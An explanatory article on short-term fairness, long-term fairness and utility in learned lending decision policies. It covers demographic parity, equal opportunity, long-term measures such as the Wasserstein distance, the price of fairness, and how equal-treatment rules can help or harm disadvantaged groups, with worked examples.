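# Short-term fairness, long-term fairness and utility in learned decision policies: the trade-offs and how they have been measured

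## Learned decision policies and the three things asked of them

Banks, employers and colleges use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a place. A learned decision policy is a rule of this kind. A computer fits it to past data, and it gives each person a probability of a favourable decision. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether such rules treat groups, usually defined by race or gender, equally. Most of this research covers one batch of applicants and one set of decisions. But a loan changes the borrower's finances, and the lender may assess the same person again a year later. A smaller body of work, most of it since 2018, therefore follows decision policies through later rounds and judges them on three counts: whether they treat the groups equally in each round, whether the groups end up equally well placed, and how much the decision-maker gains. These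 are usually called short-term fairness, long-term fairness and utility.

### A lender and two groups

Lending is the standard example, and later papers often use the model from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018). Applicants belong to either group A, which is disadvantaged, or group B. Each applicant has a credit score x, and the probability of repaying, ρ(x), rises with x. The lender approves some applicants and then finds out which of them repay. (It never learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which is a separate problem.) Repayment raises a borrower's score and default lowers it, so the lender's decisions change the population it faces in the next round. Liu and colleagues point out that the same structure fits college admissions, where graduating or dropping out affects a student's later prospects, and advertising, where an unwanted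 advertisement can put a person off the product.

The policy π(x, j) is the probability that the lender approves someone with score x in group j. Most of these models use a threshold policy, in which the lender approves everyone above a cut-off score and nobody below it. This makes sense when the lender's expected profit and the borrower's expected change in score both increase with the current score, because a threshold policy is then best for both the lender and the group's average score among all policies that approve the same share of the group. The cut-off may differ between groups. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that group-specific cut-offs may face legal challenges, but some fairness requirements are generally impossible to meet without them.

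Utility is what the lender expects to gain, added up over everyone it approves:

U(π) = Σⱼ gⱼ Σₓ pⱼ(x) π(x, j) u(x)

Here gⱼ is group j's share of the population, pⱼ(x) is the share of group j with score x, and u(x) is the expected profit on a loan to someone with score x. This profit is the gain from repayment times the probability of repayment, minus the loss from default times the probability of default.

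The lender below is invented, but its numbers match one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, so the example can be compared with published results.

| What happens to the applicant | Lender's gain | Change in the applicant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | +1 | +75 |
| Approved, defaults | −4 | −150 |
| Refused | 0 | 0 |

For this lender, u(x) = ρ(x) − 4(1 − ρ(x)). If borrowers repay 90 of 100 loans, the lender earns 90 − 40 = 50.

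Papers use different terms for these quantities. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) calls the lender's gain "reward" and uses "utility" for what applicants get out of the process. In the paper, the lender pays a cost c for every approval and receives 1 if the borrower repays, so a repaid loan is worth 1 − c and a default is worth −c. At c = 0.8, these values are 0.2 and −0.8, the same one-to-four ratio as in the table.

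### Equal treatment within a round

Short-term fairness means equal decisions or equal error rates across groups within one round or a short window. Most of the literature uses one of two versions. Let D = 1 if the lender approves an applicant and Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, and let G be the applicant's group.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B)

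A lender that approves 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 80 of 200 from group B satisfies demographic parity, because it approves 40% of each group. A looser criterion, which some researchers link to the "80% rule" in American legal writing, flags a policy when one group's approval rate is at or below 80% of the other's.

Equal opportunity applies the same test only to people who would repay:

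Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

If 50 applicants in group A and 160 in group B would repay, a lender that approves 40 of the first and 128 of the second satisfies equal opportunity, because both approval rates are 80%. Equal opportunity does not restrict how many future defaulters the lender approves. Equalised odds is a stricter rule that also requires equal approval rates across the two groups among applicants who would default.

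In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. They gave two reasons, both of which go back to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. The first is that a lender can meet demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on one group. The second is that demographic parity can reduce the lender's earnings. Suppose that each group sends 100 applicants, of whom 50 in group A and 80 in group B would repay, and that the lender can predict repayment perfectly. Without a parity requirement, it approves those 130 people and earns 130. Under demographic parity, its best course is to approve 50 from each group, which earns 100 and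 turns away 30 people in group B who would have repaid.

A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity, and the criterion becomes easier to meet as predictions improve, which gives the lender a reason to collect better data. Equal opportunity also takes the difference in repayment as given. In the example, the lender satisfies it while approving 50% of group A and 80% of group B. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on why repayment differs between the groups and whether the difference will last, which neither criterion takes into account.

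### The same lender over many rounds

To study what lasts, researchers usually describe the lender's situation as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action yields a reward and changes the state in which the next action is taken. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, gloss its parts with a bank, and they carry over directly:

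- The state is what the lender faces now: an applicant's group and score or, in larger models, those of everybody who applies in that round.
- The action is to approve or refuse.
- The reward is the lender's gain in that round, so +1, −4 or 0 in the running example.
- The transition is the rule that gives the probability of each next state. An approved applicant with a score of 600 moves to 675 with probability ρ(600) and to 450 otherwise.
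- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9 a gain of 1 ten rounds from now is worth about 0.35 today.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and that the earlier history adds nothing. A full description also needs a starting distribution of scores. The lender's aim is then to find the policy π with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

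E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ, aₜ and r are the state, the action and the reward in round t. With γ = 0 only the current round counts, and the best policy is the myopic one, which refuses every applicant on whom the lender expects to lose money. With γ close to 1 the lender may do better by accepting a small expected loss now on someone who, after repaying, will be a profitable customer for years.

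Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding such a policy by trial and error. The program runs its current policy for many rounds and records the states, decisions and rewards. In the common variants, it then estimates for each decision whether the total reward that followed was higher or lower than the policy usually obtains from that state. It raises the probability of the decisions that did better, lowers the probability of the others, and repeats the process. These methods need an environment to run in, but no formula for the transition. They also need a lot of data, so Gohar and colleagues consider them often unsuitable for real-world use.

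This objective has no term for groups. A researcher who wants a fair policy must first choose a kind of fairness, then add it as a constraint or as a penalty on the reward.

### Why there are three aims

Short-term and long-term fairness are separate goals, alongside profit, because equal treatment in every round doesn't always produce equal groups. In the running example, suppose the lender approves half of each group, so that demographic parity holds exactly, and that 90% of the borrowers in group B repay but only 70% of those in group A. The average borrower gains 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150 = 52.5 points in B and 0.7 × 75 − 0.3 × 150 = 7.5 points in A. Since refused applicants' scores don't change, the gap between the groups' average scores widens by 22.5 points in a single round, and it keeps widening for as long as repayment rates differ in this way.

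Equal opportunity does not guarantee long-term fairness either. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), which presents a lending simulator, notes that a policy can approve creditworthy applicants at equal rates in both groups while the groups' wealth diverges sharply. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) similarly concludes from its own lending simulation that policies that satisfy a fairness measure at each step can still widen the credit score gap over a long horizon.

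Pursuing long-term fairness can also conflict with short-term fairness. To close the score gap, a lender would look for applicants in group A who are likely to repay and lend to more of them than profit alone justifies. Liu and colleagues describe a policy of this type, which maximises group A's average score gain subject to a cap on the lender's lost profit. The calculation leaves out group B, so the two groups' approval rates can differ, both overall and among people who would repay.

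*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) treats short-term and long-term fairness as separate requirements. It defines short-term fairness in terms of the decisions a policy makes about the people taking part in the system over a given period. Long-term fairness requires that groups end up with the same distribution of relevant features, such as credit scores. Other researchers compare groups' average scores, wealth or accumulated decisions, and the choice of measure can affect whether a policy counts as fair.

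Utility has to be one of the three requirements because both kinds of short-term fairness are trivial to satisfy without it. A lender that refuses everyone has equal approval rates across groups in every round, both among all applicants and among those who would repay. It also earns nothing, and in the running example it leaves the gap between the groups unchanged.

### Who wants what, and where the numbers come from

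The three aims roughly match three groups of people. The decision-maker cares about utility and usually chooses the policy. Regulators have mainly cared about short-term fairness, since anti-discrimination law deals with decisions and practices as they stand; Hu and colleagues cite American employment law as a reason to enforce it throughout. Regulatory pressure in the United States has since weakened. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission, in line with other federal agencies, had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, which concern rules that fall harder on a protected group even if nobody intended it. In October two community organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections in the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act,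 according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

Applicants have a stake in both short-term and long-term fairness. Most want to be approved today, so *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) counts refusal as a burden on the applicant and compares that burden across groups. But it also notes that applicants who are unlikely to repay may be worse off with the loan, because they would probably default.

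Almost all measurements of the trade-offs between these aims come from simulation. Palit and colleagues explain why the alternatives are poor. An ordinary credit dataset covers one point in time under one approval rule, so it doesn't show how people would have fared under another. A live experiment would show this, but to measure long-term harm to a group, a lender would have to deploy rules that it expects to do harm. Palit and colleagues regard this as ethically indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending regulation.

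The simulations often begin with real data. Liu and colleagues started from 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with repayment records, a source still in use in 2026. But the changes in score that follow a loan, a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default, are modelling choices. For this reason *FairSense* (2025), a method for analysing long-term fairness by simulation, took its environment parameters from existing studies, and it cautions that the results are only as valid as the environment model. Models also differ in how a default affects the borrower. It lowers the borrower's score in the lending model of Liu and colleagues, but leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged in the simulator of Palit and colleagues. A policy that lends too freely to a disadvantaged group therefore directly harms that group only in the first model.

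## How the three quantities are measured

There are several ways to measure short-term fairness, long-term fairness and utility, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same decisions. Researchers can therefore disagree about a lending policy even when they agree on how loans change borrowers.

### Fairness of decisions, from one round to many

The simplest measure of short-term fairness is the gap between the groups' approval rates in one round. If the lender approves aⱼ of the nⱼ applicants from group j, the demographic parity gap is

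D = | a_A / n_A − a_B / n_B |

For equal opportunity, both counts include only people who would repay, so in practice the lender has to estimate the gap.

A lender can narrow the gap between two groups by approving more people in the worse-off group or fewer in the better-off group, and the size of the gap doesn't show which happened. Since approving fewer people in the better-off group does nothing for the worse-off group, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi et al.) also measures the burden on the worse-off group alone.

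When a round has few applicants, the gap is mostly noise. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) uses the example of two companies that bid the same amount for advertising space, so each should get about half of the slots. If the platform chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, there is a 34% chance that one company has had more than 60% of the slots after 10 tosses. After 100 tosses, the chance is still 3.5%. Because a rule that is fair on average can produce a lopsided run of decisions, such a run is weak evidence that the rule is biased.

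The gap measured in one round also leaves out earlier rounds. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi et al., 2024) describes two lecturers who taught 8.5 and 3.5 courses over the last four semesters, with three more courses to assign. An allocation's score is 1 minus the ratio of the difference in load to the total load. An equal split scores a perfect 1 for the new semester but 1 − 5/15 = 0.67 over the whole history, because the first lecturer is still five courses ahead. Giving all three courses to the second lecturer scores 0 for the semester and 0.87 over the history.

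Torres and colleagues also consider giving older semesters less weight. If every split from now on is equal, the discounted score reaches 0.99 after 2 semesters with a discount factor of 0.25, and after 26 semesters with a factor of 0.9. The five-course difference remains in both cases, but by then it has almost no effect on the score.

A sliding window is a cruder way to discard old decisions. In their lending simulation, Hu and colleagues compute the equal opportunity gap over the last 300 steps, with one applicant per step. This steadies the estimate, but an imbalance drops out after 300 steps whether or not the lender has made up for it. A lender that favours group A for 150 applicants and group B for the next 150 can also show no gap over the full window. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2022), which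 introduced the POCAR method, recomputes disparity at each step from data collected in past steps. If such a measure keeps the whole history, no decision drops out, but the measure reacts slowly. After 10,000 decisions, another 100 that favour one group hardly change it.

Adding up disparity over time raises the question of whether to compute the rates before or after adding. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, show how much this matters with a bank that refuses everyone in one round and approves everyone in the next:

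| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 1 of 1 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| Both rounds pooled | 1 of 101 | 100 of 101 | 99/101 ≈ 0.98 |

The sum of the two gaps is zero, while the pooled gap is close to its maximum. Xu and colleagues prefer the pooled version. For each group, they divide the expected discounted number of approvals by the expected discounted number of applicants and call the result the long-term benefit rate. For equal opportunity, they count only people who would repay. They object to adding up per-round gaps because a person's weight then depends on how many others apply at the same time. A refusal in group A counts for 1/100 in round 1, and the single approval in round 2 counts for 1. If the bank gave that approval to someone in round 1 instead, the sum would no longer be zero. A bank that minimises the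 sum therefore has a reason to approve people from group A only when few of them apply.

That is a good argument against summing, but pooling also has a weakness. In each round of the example the bank treated the groups alike, and the pooled gap exists because most of group A applied in the bad round. The pooled gap is the right measure if the bank tightened its rule because group A was applying, but it mostly reflects bad luck if the bank had run out of money that month.

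Pooled totals also do not reflect the order of decisions. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In one plan, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B receives the same in each of the last two. In the other, each country receives 10,000 doses every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses in total, but after two months of the first plan, country A has received 40,000 and country B has received none.

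Alamdari and colleagues therefore distinguish assessments of fairness by their timing: once at the end, at regular intervals (periodic fairness), at every step (anytime fairness), or whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses (bounded fairness). The lopsided vaccine plan would pass if checked every four months but fail if checked every two. The method of combining the checks also matters, since an average lets good months offset bad ones.

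Checking at every step has the opposite problem. The first dose has to go to somebody, so no plan can be exactly equal from the start. Cano and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance and a burn-in time, an initial period that isn't counted. In the advertising example, running fairness requires each company's share to stay between 40% and 60% at every step after the burn-in, so it ignores anyone treated unfairly before then. Limit fairness requires the share to converge to 50%. Because no finite number of decisions affects the limit, a platform could satisfy limit fairness by giving one company the first 1,000 slots and alternating strictly after that.

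Several of these papers use "long-term fairness" to mean equality over a whole sequence of decisions. But they count loans, slots or doses, and don't measure the state people end up in.

### Fairness of the state people end up in

Long-term fairness in the sense of Hu and colleagues compares the groups' situations after many rounds. Write μⱼ(t) for the average score of group j in round t. The simplest measure follows one group:

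change in mean = μⱼ(T) − μⱼ(0)

After a single round, this change equals Σₓ pⱼ(x) π(x, j) Δ(x), where Δ(x) is the expected change in score for an approved applicant. In the running example, Δ(x) = 75ρ(x) − 150(1 − ρ(x)). A positive total means improvement, zero means stagnation, and a negative total means the policy harms the group. But both groups can improve while the gap between them widens, as happened when the lender approved half of each group.

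The gap between means puts the groups side by side:

gap = | μ_A(T) − μ_B(T) |

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call a policy α-fair if this gap is at most α after the decisions have taken effect. They acknowledge that a measure of averages does not protect individuals or rule out "fairness gerrymandering", in which a policy looks fair to a group as a whole but is unfair to some part of it. A lender can also close the gap by lowering group B's scores, so reporting the change in each group's mean alongside the gap is useful.

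Two groups can have the same average credit score but very different distributions of scores. Suppose everyone in group A scores 650, while half of group B scores 550 and the other half 750. Both means are 650, so the gap between them is zero, but a lender with a cut-off of 700 would approve nobody in group A and half of group B.

The Wasserstein distance picks up this difference. It is the average distance that scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's, by the cheapest rearrangement. For a single score it has a simple formula:

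W = ∫ | F_A(x) − F_B(x) | dx

Here Fⱼ(x) is the share of group j with a score of x or less. Between 550 and 750, F_B is ½, while F_A is 0 below 650 and 1 above it. The two therefore differ by ½ over 200 points, so W = 100. The same result follows from the fact that everyone in group B is 100 points away from 650.

Other researchers care about qualification, the probability that a person would repay, and compare it once the groups have settled down. If a policy stays the same for long enough, each group's scores may reach a stationary distribution pⱼ*(x), which no longer changes from round to round. The share of the group that would repay is then qⱼ* = Σₓ pⱼ*(x) ρ(x), and the gap in qualification rates at equilibrium is

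| q_A* − q_B* |

This says nothing about how long the groups take to get there or what happens to people on the way. (A related measure, qualification gain parity, compares how much each group's qualification improves.)

Jabbari and Wang point out that similar average scores indirectly lead to similar average qualification, because the probability of success rises with the score. This relationship can be weak. Suppose that the two groups in the example have settled at their scores, and that people repay with probability 0.5 at a score of 550, 0.9 at 650 and 0.96 at 750. Then 90% of group A would repay but only 73% of group B, although their average scores are identical.

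Wealth can replace the score altogether. Palit and colleagues report the gap between men's and women's average wealth, together with an inequality ratio that subtracts what each group started with:

inequality ratio = (μ_M(t) − μ_M(0)) / (μ_F(t) − μ_F(0))

An inequality ratio of 1 means that both groups have gained the same amount, which leaves any initial gap unchanged. The wealth gap is an absolute value, so it does not show which group is ahead. When Palit and colleagues trained two learning programs to raise the poorer group's wealth, the final gaps were similar, at 3,190 and 3,082, but the inequality ratios were 10.2 and 0.10. In one simulation men's wealth grew about ten times as much as women's, and in the other it was the reverse.

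### What a small Wasserstein distance guarantees

Hu and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it limits how unequal later decisions can be. Let h(x) be the probability of approval at score x, and suppose that it changes smoothly, by at most L for each point of score:

| h(x) − h(y) | ≤ L · | x − y | for all scores x and y

If the Wasserstein distance between the groups is d, the demographic parity gap is at most L · d. They derive this from a general theorem, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, but a direct argument also works:

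1. Pair the members of group A with members of group B so that the average difference in score within a pair is as small as possible. By definition, that average is d. (If the groups differ in size, pair equal shares of each group instead of whole people.)
2. In a pair with scores x and y, the two approval probabilities differ by at most L · |x − y|.
3. Take the average over all pairs. Group A's approval rate is the average of h(x) and group B's is the average of h(y), so the gap between the rates is no larger than the average difference within pairs. By step 2, that average is at most L · d.

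Suppose a policy approves nobody who scores below 650 and everybody who scores above 850, with the probability of approval rising linearly in between. The probability changes by at most L = 0.005 per point, so the gap in approval rates between the two groups above can be at most 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. The actual gap is 0.25, because nobody in group A gets a loan, while group B members who score 550 have no chance of approval and those who score 750 have a 50% chance.

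The result requires a smooth policy. A cut-off at 700 has no finite L because the approval probability jumps from 0 to 1. If everyone in group A scores 699 and everyone in group B scores 701, the Wasserstein distance is only 2, but the lender approves none of A and all of B. Under the smooth policy, the approval rates of the same two groups could differ by at most 0.01. The smoothness requirement limits the result considerably, since threshold policies are standard in lending models. The result also covers only policies that ignore group membership, because a lender with separate rules for the two groups can treat them differently even when their scores have the same distribution.

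For equal opportunity, Hu and colleagues need more assumptions. The probability of repaying must depend on the score through a function g(x) that is the same for both groups and also smooth, with its own constant L_g. The groups must also have the same overall repayment rate, P(Y = 1). The equal opportunity gap is then at most

(L + L_g) · d / P(Y = 1)

This is because the approval rate among people who would repay equals the average of h(x) · g(x) divided by the repayment rate. Since h and g both lie between 0 and 1, their product changes by at most L + L_g per point, so the earlier argument applies to the product.

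A similar bound holds without assuming equal repayment rates, which is a strong assumption for groups that start out unequal. The same pairing argument, applied to g, shows that the repayment rates differ by at most L_g · d. Including that difference in the calculation replaces L + L_g with L + 2L_g, and P(Y = 1) with the repayment rate of either group. The bound is of little use when few people would repay, because the denominator is then small.

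### Utility over one round and over many

Per-round utility, Uₜ, is the lender's expected gain in round t. Cumulative utility is Σₜ Uₜ, and discounted utility is Σₜ γᵗ Uₜ. Jabbari and Wang sum utility over all rounds without discounting. Palit and colleagues give their lender a discounted objective but report its cumulative profit.

The choice matters most for policies that earn less at first and more later. Suppose a myopic lender earns 100 in every round. A fairer lender earns 70 in the first round, 90 in the second and 110 in each round after that, because some of the riskier borrowers it accepted have become good customers.

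| Rounds counted | Myopic lender | Fairer lender | Shortfall of the fairer lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 30% |
| 2 | 200 | 160 | 20% |
| 5 | 500 | 490 | 2% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,040 | −4% |

Discounting has a similar effect to shortening the horizon. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the fairer lender is 15% behind at γ = 0.5 and about 4% ahead at γ = 0.9.

Some studies measure utility by the accuracy of decisions instead of by profit. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this measure can reward a lender for doing harm. If an applicant near the cut-off gets a loan and defaults, the applicant's score falls, and the lender can more easily tell that it should refuse them next time. The lender then makes fewer expected errors, although the borrower is worse off.

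### Putting a price on fairness

The price of fairness is the share of the best attainable utility that the decision-maker loses by meeting a fairness requirement:

price of fairness = 1 − U(best fair policy) / U(best policy)

If the best policy earns 100 and the best fair policy earns 90, the price is 10%. That figure applies to one instance, meaning one set of score distributions, repayment probabilities and payoffs. Jabbari and Wang use the worst-case price, the largest over all instances, and prove theorems about how it changes with the horizon.

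As long as the best policy earns something, the price of fairness cannot be negative, because the best policy earns at least as much as the fair one. The −4% in the table therefore shows that the myopic policy is not the best one over ten rounds, and it should not be read as a price of fairness. In simulations the best policy may be unknown, so researchers compare the fair policy with the profit-seeking policy they managed to train.

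The results of Palit and colleagues show how the choice of baseline can distort the measured cost of fairness. Their policy with the smallest wealth gap earned 4.91 million. That is about a third less than the 7.50 million earned by one learning program trained only for profit, but 4.5 times the 1.09 million earned by another. The first comparison is more informative because both programs used the same learning method, which takes into account how applicants respond to decisions. The second comparison mixes the effect of fairness with the effect of a better method.

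A single price covers only one level of fairness. A utility-fairness frontier shows the whole range. It consists of the Pareto-optimal policies, those for which no other policy does better on one count without doing worse on the other. Valdrighi and colleagues trace it by minimising

(1 − λ) · (lender's loss) + λ · (unfairness)

for values of λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the lender's loss matters, and at λ = 1 only unfairness does.

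Researchers usually compute the frontier from current applicants, but each policy will later be applied to a population it has helped create. Suppose policy P earns 100 on today's applicants with a disparity of 0.20, and policy Q earns 96 with a disparity of 0.10. Both can be on the frontier. If P then earns 101 on the population it produces and Q earns 104 on its own, with disparities unchanged, Q is better on both measures and P is no longer on the frontier. Valdrighi and colleagues found such cases in a simulation that starts from American credit scores. When refusals cost the lender nothing, policies with a small λ did worse than fairer ones after one round of score changes.

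The slope of the frontier gives the utility lost per unit of disparity removed:

(U₀ − U₁) / (D₀ − D₁)

where U₀ and D₀ belong to the comparison policy and U₁ and D₁ to the fairer one. Suppose a lender can earn 100 with a disparity of 0.20, 90 with 0.10, or 60 with none. The first ten percentage points cost 1 each and the last ten cost 3 each. The average of 2 describes neither step. If the lender's present policy is a poor one that earns 80 with a disparity of 0.30, moving to the policy that earns 90 removes disparity and raises profit, so the ratio is negative.

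In the simulation of Palit and colleagues, profit fell from 7.50 million to 4.91 million as the wealth gap fell from 1,181 to 47, a loss of about 2,280 in profit for each unit by which the gap narrowed. This figure cannot be compared with the profit lost per percentage point of approval rates, or even with the profit lost per unit of wealth in a simulator with a different number of borrowers. The ratio is also unstable when disparity hardly changes, because random variation between simulation runs can then account for most of the measured change in disparity.

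Both ratios depend on what researchers count as utility, and the price of fairness is especially sensitive to whether utility includes what the decision-maker would have had anyway. Suppose a lender starts with 1,000 and can earn 100, or 50 under a fairness requirement. The price of fairness is 50% of earnings, but if the starting balance counts as reward, the totals are 1,100 and 1,050 and the price is only 4.5%. Hu and colleagues avoid this in their lending simulation by defining reward as the change in the bank's profit. In their epidemic simulation, though, the reward is the share of the population that is not infected, which includes people who would have stayed healthy without a vaccine. If 80% stay healthy without vaccination, 90% under the best policy and 88% under a fair one, the price is 2% of the reward but 20% of what vaccination achieves.

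A reward that can fall below zero causes a worse problem, because the price of fairness can then have the wrong sign. In another simulation, Hu and colleagues credit the decision-maker for incidents it discovers and subtract a penalty for those it misses. If the best policy scores −10 and the fair policy −15, the formula gives a price of −50%, as if fairness had increased the reward. In such cases it is safer to report the difference in reward, here 5 points.

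## How one round of equal treatment can help or harm a group

People usually justified fairness criteria by the intuition that they benefit disadvantaged groups. In 2018 Liu and colleagues tested that intuition in a very simple model, with one round of lending followed by one change in scores, and found that it can be wrong. Their paper won a best paper award at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning and started much of the debate about long-term fairness.

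Because loans change scores, a group's mean score after the round depends on how many of its members the lender approves. A fairness criterion affects the mean by changing that number.

### Two break-even points

With the running example's payoffs (+1 or −4 for the lender, +75 or −150 points for the borrower), the expected profit on a loan is 5ρ − 4, so the lender breaks even at ρ = 0.80. The expected change in the borrower's score is 225ρ − 150, which is zero at ρ = 0.667.

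| Probability of repaying | Lender's expected profit | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.50 | +52.5 |
| 0.80 | 0 | +30 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +18.75 |
| 0.667 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −1.00 | −15 |

Each break-even point equals the loss from default divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from repayment. For the lender this is 4/5, and for the score it is 150/225.

A lender that maximises profit refuses applicants with a repayment probability between 0.667 and 0.80, although a loan would raise their scores on average. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a fairness requirement can therefore reduce unfairness without reducing the new borrowers' expected qualification, as long as the cut-off does not fall below 0.667. The lender loses money on these extra loans on average, and may or may not recover it later. Below 0.667, a loan harms both the lender and the applicant on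 average.

Liu and colleagues assume that the lender's break-even repayment probability is higher than the score's, because a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when a borrower repays. Under this assumption, profit maximisation never lowers a group's mean score, because everyone the lender approves has a positive expected change in score. This would no longer hold if a default lowered a score by 450 points instead of 150. The score would then break even at a repayment probability of 0.857, and the lender would profit from lending to people at 0.82, whose scores would fall by 19.5 points on average.

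### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plot the change in a group's mean score against the share of the group that the lender approves, and call this the outcome curve. Group A below is an invented example with 100 members in five bands of 20, and the lender approves the most reliable band first.

| Share of A approved | Repayment probability of the last 20 approved | Change in A's mean score | Lender's profit from A |
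|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | +10.5 | +10 |
| 40% | 0.75 | +14.25 | +5 |
| 60% | 0.60 | +11.25 | −15 |
| 80% | 0.40 | −0.75 | −55 |
| 100% | 0.20 | −21.75 | −115 |

The first loans raise the mean score quickly because they go to people who will probably repay. The next 20 raise it less, and the 20 after that begin to lower it. The curve has this shape whenever the expected change in score rises with the score, because each further loan then goes to someone whose prospects are no better than the last borrower's.

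Liu and colleagues call a fall in the group's mean score active harm. In the example, this begins when the lender approves more than about 79% of group A. They also compare each policy with profit maximisation, under which the lender approves 20% of the group and raises its mean by 10.5 points. A policy that raises the mean by more than this causes relative improvement, and one that does worse causes relative harm. In the example, approval rates between 20% and about 61% cause relative improvement. Between 61% and 79%, the mean still rises, but by less than under profit maximisation.

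These terms describe a group's average, so some members can be worse off even when the average gain is largest. Group A's average gain is largest when the lender approves 40 people. The lender can expect 33 of them to repay and 7 to default, and each person who defaults loses 150 points.

### How the criteria move a group along the curve

Suppose that group B is better off and that group A makes up 15% of all applicants. In group B, 80% of members repay with probability 0.90 and the other 20% with probability 0.50, so a profit-maximising lender approves 80% of B. The lender still maximises profit, but now subject to each fairness criterion in turn, and it can choose by lottery among people with equal scores.

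| Policy | A approved | B approved | Change in A's mean | Change in B's mean | Profit per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20% | 80% | +10.5 | +42 | 35.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 60% | 72% | +11.25 | +37.8 | 28.3 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 80% | −0.75 | +42 | 25.8 |

Demographic parity harms group A here because the lender accepts losses on loans to A in order to make more profitable loans to group B. If both approval rates rise from 60% to 80%, then among 100 applicants the lender makes 3 more loans in A, losing 2 on each, and 17 more in B, earning 0.5 on each. It makes these loans because the gain of 8.5 exceeds the loss of 6, but the additional borrowers in A repay with a probability of only 0.40.

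If group A were larger, the same lender would settle on a different rate:

- When A is less than a fifth of applicants, the lender approves 80% of each group and A's mean falls.
- Between a fifth and a third, it approves 60% and A's mean rises by 11.25 points.
- Between a third and two thirds, it approves 40%, which is the best possible rate for A.
- Above two thirds, it approves 20%. Group A gets what it would have had without the rule, and B loses most of its loans.

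So the same rule, applied to the same people in group A, can produce the best outcome on the curve or active harm, depending on how many people are in group B. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if the approval rate that suits B would lower A's mean score, demographic parity causes active harm whenever A's share of the population is small enough. They also prove that, under weaker conditions, it brings relative improvement for a range of population shares. When profit maximisation approves a smaller share of A than of B, demographic parity never approves less of A than profit maximisation does, so its danger to A is over-lending.

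Equal opportunity can also lead to over-lending, for the same reason. If A made up only 10% of applicants in the example, equal opportunity would raise A's approval rate to about 73% but its mean score by only 3.7 points, which is relative harm. But equal opportunity is often more cautious than demographic parity. Suppose the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but A's is shifted downwards, the probability of repaying rises linearly with the score, and approving everyone above A's average would raise A's mean. Liu and colleagues show that, under these assumptions, equal opportunity brings improvement wherever demographic parity does, and also for some population shares at which demographic parity causes active harm.

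Unlike demographic parity, equal opportunity can lead the lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group, A, than it would if it only maximised profit. This happens when the profit-maximising policy approves a smaller share of A than of B but a larger share of A's future repayers than of B's. Liu and colleagues trace the effect to high inequality within group A. Suppose that 40% of A repay with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.10, while 60% of B repay with probability 0.90 and the rest with probability 0.70. A profit-maximising lender approves 40% of A and 60% of B, which covers 86% of the future repayers in A but only 66% of those in B. To equalise these figures, the lender must either lend at a loss in B or refuse reliable applicants in A. If A is a fifth of the population, refusing applicants in A loses less money. A's approval rate drops to about 30%, and the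 rise in its mean score shrinks from 25.5 points to 19.4. Demographic parity is better for A in this population, because the lender meets it by cutting B's approval rate to 40% and leaving A's unchanged.

Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity is always safer for the group. Liu and colleagues report settings where demographic parity harms the group and equal opportunity helps it, and others where the reverse is true. A lender needs the full score distributions of both groups to tell which case applies. The findings are qualitatively the same for softer versions of the criteria, which penalise unequal rates instead of forbidding them.

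A lender that wants to maximise A's average gain within a cap on lost profit can use the outcome curve to choose its approval rate. It approves the share at which the curve peaks or, if that costs too much, the largest share the cap allows. In the first example, the peak is at 40% and costs the lender 5 for every 100 members of A. Under a cap of 2, the lender could approve 28%, which would raise the mean by 12 points. Unlike the two fairness criteria, this approach needs a reliable estimate of how loans change scores.

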